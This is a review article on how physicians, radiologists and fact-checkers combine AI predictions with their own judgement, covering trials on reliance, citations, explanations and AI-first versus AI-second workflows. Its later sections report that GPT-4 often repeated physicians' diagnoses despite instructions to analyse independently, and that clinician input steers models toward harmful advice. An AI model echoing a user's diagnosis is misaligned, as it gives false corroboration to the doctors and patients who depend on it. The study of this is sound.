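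When a miss costs less than about $100, nearly every case goes to the AI. As the cost rises, radiologists take part in up to 51% of cases, mostly working without the AI. This is because radiologists gain most from the AI when its prediction is confidently negative, and in those cases the AI does even better alone. When its prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better without it. They also took about 4% longer when they saw the prediction. With ideal reasoners, the division of work would be quite different, and only 21% of cases would go to the AI alone even if a miss cost $10,000.

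Nobody has tried this policy in a hospital. It deals with one finding at a time, but an AI's predictions can be certain for a patient's heart and uncertain for their lungs. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they received only the uncertain ones.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for a similar separation of roles in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they propose. The AI can go first, for instance by preparing the clinical background from a patient's records for the radiologist to interpret. The radiologist can go first and leave the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. Or a department can divide up the cases, so that the AI clears normal scans and passes on the abnormal ones. A trauma centre might have the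 AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and the doctor go first when residents are learning.

Only the last of these proposals is close to what the X-ray experiment supports. The other two divide the stages of a case between the radiologist and the AI, which the experiment did not test, and Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy and patient outcomes. Their claim that current evidence favours neither full automation nor fully integrated assistance also needs to be weighed against the Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers. Rajpurkar has a company in the field, a2z Radiology AI, so he has a stake in how hospitals use such tools.

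One reply is that radiologists have information the model lacks, and the experiment supports this. Access to patient histories improved their accuracy, and among cases to which the AI gave similar probabilities, the radiologists gave higher probabilities when the finding was present. That is a good argument for keeping radiologists involved, but a weaker one for showing them the AI's prediction, because having the history did not make them noticeably better at using the prediction. Their advantage may also shrink if models can be trained on patient histories, which Agarwal and colleagues explain is hard because of privacy rules and the work of removing identifying details. A model that used both the notes and the image would have some of the radiologist's context, and its result would overlap even more with the radiologist's own.

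Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist quoted in Medical Brief, says that a human and a machine together have outperformed either one alone since the 1980s. The X-ray data fit this claim in the sense that the two readings together contain more information than either alone. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. The AI reached 0.85 on this measure, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings reached 0.88. Radiologists who combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement themselves did not get this benefit. A hospital could in principle collect both readings separately and merge them with a formula, though Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might start to exaggerate their probabilities if they knew this was being done.

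Alex Moehring, another author, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy about two possible remedies. One is to train people to combine probabilities, which Moehring considers hard. The other is to train the AI to focus on what the radiologist isn't already looking at. The AI's reading would then be nearly independent of the radiologist's, so radiologists would no longer be wrong to treat it as independent. Such an AI might be less accurate by itself than one built only for accuracy, but still be more useful to a radiologist.

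### Overconfidence among fact-checkers

Two of the same researchers ran a related experiment on fact-checking with the economist Alexander Wolitzky (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). In July 2024, they recruited 1,501 American adults online, all lay people, and asked them to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw the probability that GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave each statement of being true. GPT-4o had no web access. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements shown with a 70% probability were true.

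The participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But when the AI's probability was near 50%, participants were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI.

The researchers estimate that the fact-checkers would have been right only about 67% of the time without an AI assessment. The AI therefore improved their accuracy by about six percentage points, whereas on average it did not help the radiologists. Part of the reason may be that the fact-checkers' information overlapped less with the AI's. A radiologist and CheXpert study the same image, but a person with a search engine and a language model without one draw on different sources. Their judgements were only weakly correlated once the truth of the statement was taken into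 account, and ignoring such a small overlap does little harm.

The two groups also underrelied on the AI for different reasons: the radiologists gave it too little weight, while the fact-checkers gave it about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Of the statements the fact-checkers rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Evidence of an AI's accuracy could help people who distrust it, but the fact-checkers probably needed evidence of their own mistakes. Radiologists may need some too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the X-ray data by Daniel Martin, who found that radiologists with a more accurate view of their own skill gained more from the AI. Another reanalysis found that experience did not reliably predict who would gain.

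The best policy in the fact-checking study was to let the AI decide on statements where it was confident and give people the rest. The researchers predicted 75.1% accuracy if people saw the AI's probability on the remaining statements and 74.8% if they didn't. In a second round of the experiment, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the researchers estimate that the best policy would still give people some statements but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

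### Conflicting results in hospital departments

Radiologists in an experiment see a new tool for a few hours and never meet its designers or discuss it with colleagues. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, instead observed radiologists in a major US hospital where three departments used AI tools for breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. In all three, the AI's results often conflicted with the radiologist's first judgement and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain.

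Only one department regularly took the AI's results into account in its final judgements. Its radiologists questioned each result, trying to work out what the AI might have responded to and how that related to what they had seen themselves. The other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results had little effect on their conclusions.

In terms of the Bayesian rule, these radiologists were trying to find out what the AI added to their own reading, something the radiologists in the X-ray experiment misjudged. A conflicting result is hard to weigh when a radiologist can't tell whether the AI has noticed something new or misread a shadow the radiologist has already considered. The departments differed in their tools and tasks, so the comparison doesn't establish that questioning was the cause. The study did not measure whether the engaged department made better diagnoses. Questioning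 also takes time, and the radiologists in the X-ray experiment spent less than three minutes on each patient.

Radiologists can become less reluctant to accept an AI's results as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some individuals rejected half of the flags, while others rejected almost none.

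The fall in rejection rates could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it closely. The rates alone can't show which. In the opposite kind of disagreement, a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, but a real clot can also dissolve within weeks under treatment.

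### Malpractice risk for overruling an AI

Legal risk can affect how far radiologists follow an AI, whatever they think of its accuracy. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might see a doctor who overruled an AI. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient was left with permanent brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. Both figures were higher than when the AI had also missed the problem. Many jurors would have sided with the patient anyway, so these percentages alone don't measure the AI's effect.

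Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong, probably because dismissing a flag looks less careless when jurors know the system often raises false alarms than when they assume it is never wrong.

In both cases the radiologist dismissed something the AI had flagged, so the legal pressure is mainly to act on the AI's flags. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury. Accepting a false flag leads to another scan, which costs money and worries the patient but seldom results in a lawsuit. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary follow-up to protect themselves. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to do this even when they doubted the AI's finding.

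Agarwal and colleagues tested whether their results could be explained by radiologists only ever revising probabilities upwards, perhaps because liability makes it risky to rule a finding out. The data didn't fit this explanation, because the radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. But they were reading past patients' X-rays and couldn't be sued, so liability could still have this effect in practice.

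Following an AI also carries legal risk. Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that doctors may be exposed to liability if they accept a recommendation that departs from the standard of care. But he has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI so far, so how juries will treat doctors who follow or override an AI is mostly guesswork. For now, doctors are probably influenced more by what they expect juries to do than by actual verdicts.

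In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Depending on its wording, such a law could add to the pressure to follow the AI, because it would protect a doctor who accepted bad advice but not necessarily one who overruled good advice. Bernstein and colleagues have also found that double-checking an AI's results could make jurors less likely to think a doctor careless, though doctors may not have time to do it.

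## Dermatologists who check an AI answer against its cited sources

The AI tools in Lebovitz and colleagues' study of radiologists gave no reasons, but a language model can cite sources for its answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages about the question in a collection of documents and passes them to the model along with the question. The model then lists the passages it used so that the reader can check them.

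A cited passage can seem to support an answer when it doesn't. Suppose a pregnant woman has the form of rosacea that causes pimples, and a model suggests the antibiotic doxycycline, citing a real guideline that recommends it for this form of rosacea. Doctors normally avoid doxycycline during pregnancy, but the cited passage doesn't mention pregnancy.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use an AI's citations. They built a system called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searches 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. One language model plans the search and checks whether the passages it finds are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. The ten most relevant passages then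 go to a second model, which is instructed to answer from those passages alone and list the ones it used.

On exam questions, CORA's retrieval added little to the accuracy of strong models. GPT-5 went from 92.7% to 93.0%, and Llama 4 gained 1.4 percentage points. For questions like these, CORA mainly adds a way for readers to see where an answer came from.

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, took part, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, running on Llama-4 Scout, with up to five cited passages. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the first answer. The instructions, repeated above every rating, were to judge support separately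 from whether the answer seemed correct. The screen highlighted sentences relevant to the question but left out the titles of the guidelines and the textbook so that a prestigious name could not sway the rating.

The researchers used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, and these made up less than half of their exam collection. In a clinic, CORA would also get questions that its documents don't cover well.

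### Corrected and overturned answers

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. Thirty-seven of them improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

When the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 decisions, a RAIR of 64.3%. When the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions, an RSR of 64.6%. Physicians abandoned 23 right answers in total, 17 of them after CORA gave a wrong answer. In the other six cases, CORA had also chosen the right answer. Something in the passages may have raised a doubt, or the physician may have slipped.

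The same counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians finished with 608 right answers, so they would have done better to copy CORA every time, and the pair fell short of complementarity. They missed 61 right answers by refusing good advice and lost 17 by accepting bad advice. Chanda and colleagues pay more attention to the 17 because they consider it more dangerous for a physician to abandon a right answer. But refusing a good correction can lead to the same wrong treatment as accepting a bad suggestion.

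### Sources that seemed to support the answer

The physicians' use of advice differed sharply depending on whether they had judged at least one passage to support CORA's answer.

| First answer and advice | What the physician did | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
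| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw support in the cited sources for a wrong answer from CORA, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). They accepted supported advice only somewhat more often when it was right (77%), and with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Physicians were apparently not very good at telling whether CORA was right once a source seemed to support it.

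Physicians who saw no support also turned down 33 of 50 good corrections, so the 92% in the bottom row overstates how well they judged the advice. Much of their success against bad advice came from rejecting most advice without a convincing source.

Support was still a useful sign that CORA was right. Excluding cases where both were wrong, CORA was right in 121 of 144 disagreements where the physician saw support (84%) and in 50 of 75 where they did not (67%). Someone who knew only these rates would have sided with CORA in both groups. By the expectation standard, then, many of the 15 physicians' decisions to abandon a right answer may have been reasonable.

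If the passage was like the rosacea guideline, a careful physician could have spotted the gap. Chanda and colleagues go further and argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That is true only if the source and the exam's answer key are both correct, and medical advice can change after someone writes an exam question.

### Did the sources change the physicians' minds?

The paper's title says that language models "lead to false reliance", and its abstract says that citations created the difference between the two columns. The study can't establish that, because the physicians rated the sources themselves after seeing CORA's answer, instead of being assigned convincing or unconvincing ones. A physician who recognised the answer as something they had forgotten might have read the passages more generously and would have switched anyway. A physician who was unsure from the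 start might have been more willing both to see support in the passages and to change their answer.

The published figures imply that when CORA was right, physicians saw support in the sources in about 85% of cases if they had already chosen the same answer, but in 71% if they had chosen a different one. Physicians who already agreed may have rated the sources more generously, despite the instruction to rate them separately. But the questions that physicians got wrong may also have been harder, with less clear evidence in the guidelines, so the gap doesn't prove that their opinions influenced the ratings.

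The numbers are also small, so although the contrast between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large to dismiss as luck, its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 8 of 23 runs from 17% to 53%. It allows for several decisions by the same physician, but not for several physicians answering the same question. Most questions went to three physicians, so a few especially misleading passages could account for many of the 15 lost answers.

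Another problem with the overall gain in accuracy is that everyone got a second look at every question, and no group got one without AI. Research on exams suggests that a second look alone helps very little. In *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019) analysed 27,830 people taking a US medical licensing exam. In a block of about 44 questions, the average candidate changed 0.59 answers from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 0.4 percentage points. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, Bauer, Kopp and Fischer (2007) studied 79 medical students in Munich and found an average gain of 2.5% for those who changed any answers. Exam candidates choose which questions to revisit, but prompting people to reconsider doesn't seem to help much either.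 In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students who had to think of alternatives kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and their changes were as likely to reduce accuracy as to improve it.

CORA's own data also suggest that reconsideration explains little of the 11.8-point gain. In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and none of those physicians ended with the right answer. All 110 corrections came in decisions where CORA was right.

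It is unclear how much of the gain came from CORA's answer and how much from the passages. Physicians given the same guideline pages without the AI answer might have corrected many of the same mistakes. Those shown the answer without passages might have accepted more bad advice, or less. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these effects. It would present right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

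### Randomized tests of citations

Experiments with lay people have randomized whether an AI's answer comes with sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) had 308 American adults answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. When Theta's answer came without an explanation, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The CORA results, by contrast, might suggest that citations make people easier to mislead.

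The kind of source probably explains much of the difference. Theta's answers linked to web pages that were mostly accurate, so a reader could use them to discover that Theta was wrong. CORA gave its wrong answers after processing the passages it cited, and a passage that contributed to CORA's error may well mislead a physician too. A physician who checks CORA's answer only against the passages CORA selected isn't getting a fully independent second opinion, and the same is true of a radiologist who reads the same X-ray as an AI.

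Most of Theta's users (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Checking was even rarer in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), where 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and looked at the address behind a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers that had one. Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, though less so when the citations were random links from other people's questions. Some of the 20 participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) also trusted cited answers more without feeling they needed to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as the AI.

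In everyday use, people who open an AI's sources are often those who doubt its answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, those who checked a citation trusted the answer less, and in *Show me the evidence*, people with less trust in the AI made more use of the underlying evidence. The CORA study required every physician to rate every passage, which removes this difference between checkers and non-checkers, but probably also led the physicians to read the sources more closely than they would in a busy clinic.

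Medical training may not be enough to make someone a good judge of citations. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* reports that physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists trusted a chatbot that gave precise references more than ChatGPT, and preferred it. But the chatbot's recommendations were also right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, so the preference may have had little to do with the references.

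### Passages compared with the model's own explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people source text with showing them an explanation in a language model's own words. In the study, 162 lay people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 70% of the facts were right. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

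| Help with checking | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Model's explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but participants who saw explanations missed many more of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI that gave the answers more, although they rated the explanations no more trustworthy than other participants rated the article or the paragraphs.

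The paragraphs worked well partly because the researchers had a model invent wrong answers that were easy to disprove from the article, such as saying a study took place in Canada when it took place in Scotland. CORA's errors came from passages that could be misread. Showing people the original text probably helps them catch invented facts more than misreadings.

Theta's explanations had a similar effect to those in the animal study. Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. The exception was explanations that contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself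 and 83.3% when it didn't. An explanation can help people catch a mistake that is visible in the reasoning, but a fluent and consistent argument for a wrong answer makes them more likely to accept it.

### Explanations for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. In late 2025, each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, and did not correct the model's mistakes. The first kind was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a differential diagnosis,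 a ranked list of five possibilities with a short justification for each. The third was a chain of thought, a step-by-step argument leading to one diagnosis.

| Advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

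Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than radiologists without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists decide when to follow the model and when to overrule it. The last column supports this only when the step-by-step group is compared with the group that saw a list. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as the step-by-step group. But the step-by-step group accepted right advice more often, in 91% to 94% of cases compared with 81% to 90%.

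The list did worst when its first suggestion was wrong, which is surprising because doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of others. That can't be the whole explanation, though. In three of the seven cases where the first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, so some radiologists evidently accepted the list's ranking as correct.

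The three groups also received advice of different quality, because asking GPT-4 for a different format changed its diagnoses. The step-by-step group had the most accurate advice, which must explain some of its gain. The step-by-step format remained ahead when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. But its advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 94% with the step-by-step format, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. The researchers object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most. It does, but the quality of the advice also differed in those cases, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the format itself helps.

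The figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats. Unlike the physicians who used CORA, the radiologists never gave a diagnosis before they saw the model's, so some of those who matched a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake independently.

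## Physicians who see an AI diagnosis before or after making their own

Physicians can ask an AI for a diagnosis before or after forming their own. The order determines whether the AI's answer can influence the physician's first thoughts. It can also change the AI's answer, because a physician who already has a diagnosis may type it into the chat along with the case.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to an AI could consult it before or after making their own diagnosis. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading model, through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings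 for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. It was run only three times per case, and its lead over physicians working without it could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points. Even so, many of the physicians had access to a better answer than the one they submitted. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model well. A physician who asks a chatbot only one narrow question won't get an analysis of the whole case.

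*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a later trial in which physicians with a chatbot did better than those without one on several other patient-care tasks, and spent more time on each case.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same six cases and the same scoring to test a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, completed a total of 254 cases between December 2024 and January 2025.

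In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the AI and saw its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI gave its own analysis, and the physicians revised or kept their answers.

The system could also produce a table combining the two opinions. It listed each diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and summarised the evidence for and against. The AI-second group saw the table straight after the AI's analysis, while the AI-first group could choose to view it. Both groups could then discuss the case with the AI.

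| Who answered | Cases scored | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI second | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median, 89.5%, rounded up. The other scores in the table are means, so the fair comparison is with the AI's mean, 87%. That may slightly understate what the AI could do, because the graders counted only the first three of the seven next steps it listed, and it hadn't been told to put the best ones first. Neither group of physicians outscored the AI alone, so the trial found no complementarity.

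The first row of the table shows the AI-second group's own answers before they consulted the AI, not those of a separate control group. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes whatever these physicians would have gained from a second look alone. The 85% comes from different physicians, so its comparison with the 75% is randomized, but the AI-second group knew that help was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers. This probably didn't matter much, since the physicians without GPT-4 in the earlier trial had a median score of 74% on the same cases.

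Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their customised system. The AI alone did about equally well in both trials, so a better model can't explain it. But their participants were also more used to generative AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in 2023. The system also ensured that nearly every physician saw a full AI analysis of every case, which might have been enough to raise scores without the synthesis or the discussion. A trial comparing the customised system directly with an ordinary chatbot could settle this.

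### Final diagnoses and next steps

The overall difference between the two orders, 3 points in favour of AI first, could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. AI first had a clearer advantage on what the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, the final diagnosis and the next steps, where it scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These decisions account for four of the 19 points in the scoring scheme, so the advantage is about a third of a point. Most of the other points reward listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The statistical test treated every case as independent although most physicians contributed several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the interval suggests.

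Two things could explain this advantage. Physicians may adopt more of the AI's answer when they see it before forming their own, which helps when the AI is better than they are. Or the AI may have given better advice to the AI-first group because it had not been given a physician's answer. The trial can't separate these explanations. The trial also included no deliberate errors in the AI's advice, so it doesn't show how much harm seeing the AI's answer first would do when that answer is wrong.

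In the AI-second group, actionable scores rose after the AI's advice in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. Eleven of the 12 fell by one point and the other by two. Most gains were also one or two points, but in eight cases a physician went from zero to full marks.

The AI-first group did better on average, but the same count is impossible for them because they never recorded a diagnosis of their own before seeing the AI's list. Some of them may also have abandoned a good idea after seeing it, or never thought of the idea.

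### How the AI's answer influences the physician

Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's diagnosis is more persuasive when physicians see it before making their own, which would be an example of anchoring. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a larger American study, led by Sarah Jabbour in 2023, that tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Unlike the mammogram experiment, this study included unaided judgements for comparison. When clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided.

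Physicians sometimes agree with a wrong AI by coincidence, because the same cases are hard for both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how much of the agreement is coincidental. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and updated its list of likely diagnoses, but the doctors could see the list in only some of them.

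When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. About seven in ten of the matches that looked like following the AI might therefore have happened anyway, which the study could not have shown without consultations where the suggestion was hidden. The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant.

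Overall, doctors did better with the assistant, including the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. However, the researchers chose unusually difficult cases and barred the doctors from using any other reference, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic is probably smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

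Physicians who have already made a diagnosis may be harder to influence, but they still change their minds often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before an AI gave its answer. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of 499 disagreements, and it was right in 379 of those 395. Professors of ear medicine accepted it in 66% of disagreements, compared with about 82% for residents.

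Physicians also seem to revise their plans more often when the type of case is less familiar. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans and then saw an AI's advice. They left 22.1% of their plans unchanged for the kind of patient they normally treat, but only 7.5% for patients who would normally see a specialist. On the specialist cases, adherence to the recommendations doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. With so few physicians this is only suggestive, but one would hope to see this pattern if physicians know the limits of their knowledge.

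Physicians may respond to AI advice much as they do to advice from a human specialist. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news article, describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty judged specialist advice that they believed came from an AI or from a human. They rated the two equally highly and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate. This fits what Gaube and colleagues found with wrong advice. If the label makes so little difference, physicians' reliance on AI advice may have more to do with anchoring on any confident answer than with automation bias. But similar adoption rates don't show that the physicians relied on the advice appropriately.

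### How the physician's answer influences the AI

In the AI-second group, the AI received the physician's answers in the same message as the case. It was instructed to complete an independent analysis before considering them. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the AI's analyses often resembled the physicians' answers, so the team checked a sample of 29 encounters from each group, spread over two of the six cases.

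In 48% of the AI-second encounters, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. To estimate how much overlap to expect by chance, the researchers compared physicians' answers with the AI-first group's lists, which the AI had produced without seeing any physician's answer. All three diagnoses matched in 3% of those encounters. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small and the researchers had not originally planned this check, but the difference between 14 encounters with a full match on diagnoses and one is too large to attribute to chance.

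A language model generates its answer from everything in the conversation so far, so the physician's diagnoses remain part of its input even when it is instructed to set them aside.

This causes two problems. The AI listed five diagnoses, so if three were the physician's, only two could be new. And when a diagnosis was credited to both the physician and the AI in the synthesis, it appeared to be supported by two separate opinions, though the AI might have repeated the physician's.

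A hypothetical example shows how much less an AI's agreement supports a physician's diagnosis when the AI has seen that diagnosis. Suppose a physician is right 60% of the time. An AI that hasn't seen the physician's diagnosis gives the same one in 80% of the cases where the physician is right and 10% of the cases where the physician is wrong. An AI that has seen the diagnosis copies it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have given a different one.

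| | AI has not seen the diagnosis | AI has seen it and sometimes copies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agrees when the physician is right | 80% | 90% |
| AI agrees when the physician is wrong | 10% | 55% |
| Chance the physician is right, given agreement | 92% | 71% |
| Chance the physician is right, given disagreement | 25% | 25% |

If the independent AI agrees with the physician, the probability that the physician is right rises from 60% to 92%. If the AI that sometimes copies the physician agrees, the probability rises only to 71%. A disagreement from the copying AI is as informative as one from the independent AI, but it occurs half as often. The copying AI contradicts only 45% of the physician's wrong diagnoses, compared with 90% for the independent AI.

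In the AI-second group, where physicians made their own diagnosis first, the AI's opinion came partly from theirs, and they had no easy way to notice. Treating the two opinions as independent would be similar to the mistake of radiologists who treated an AI's reading of the same X-ray as separate evidence. Nearly all participants in both groups (96% and 97%) agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. In the AI-second group, some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas repeated.

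A physician can influence an AI's suggestions without stating a diagnosis. The assistant in the Spanish study processed only the conversation between doctor and patient. A doctor who suspects a heart problem asks about chest pain and breathlessness, so the conversation contains more about these symptoms than about anything else. This may be one reason doctors who couldn't see the AI's wrong suggestions still matched them so often.

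### Good and bad input in 61 published cases

Copying does little damage if the physician is right. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what happens when the physician is wrong. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each describing a real and usually difficult case with an expert discussion. They ran 21 configurations of eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Many were the same model with different amounts of reasoning before the answer.

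Each model analysed each case 20 times under three conditions. In the first, it had only the case. In the second, it also had an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's next steps. In the third, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with unhelpful or harmful ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The instructions, taken from the earlier trial, again told the model to analyse the case independently.

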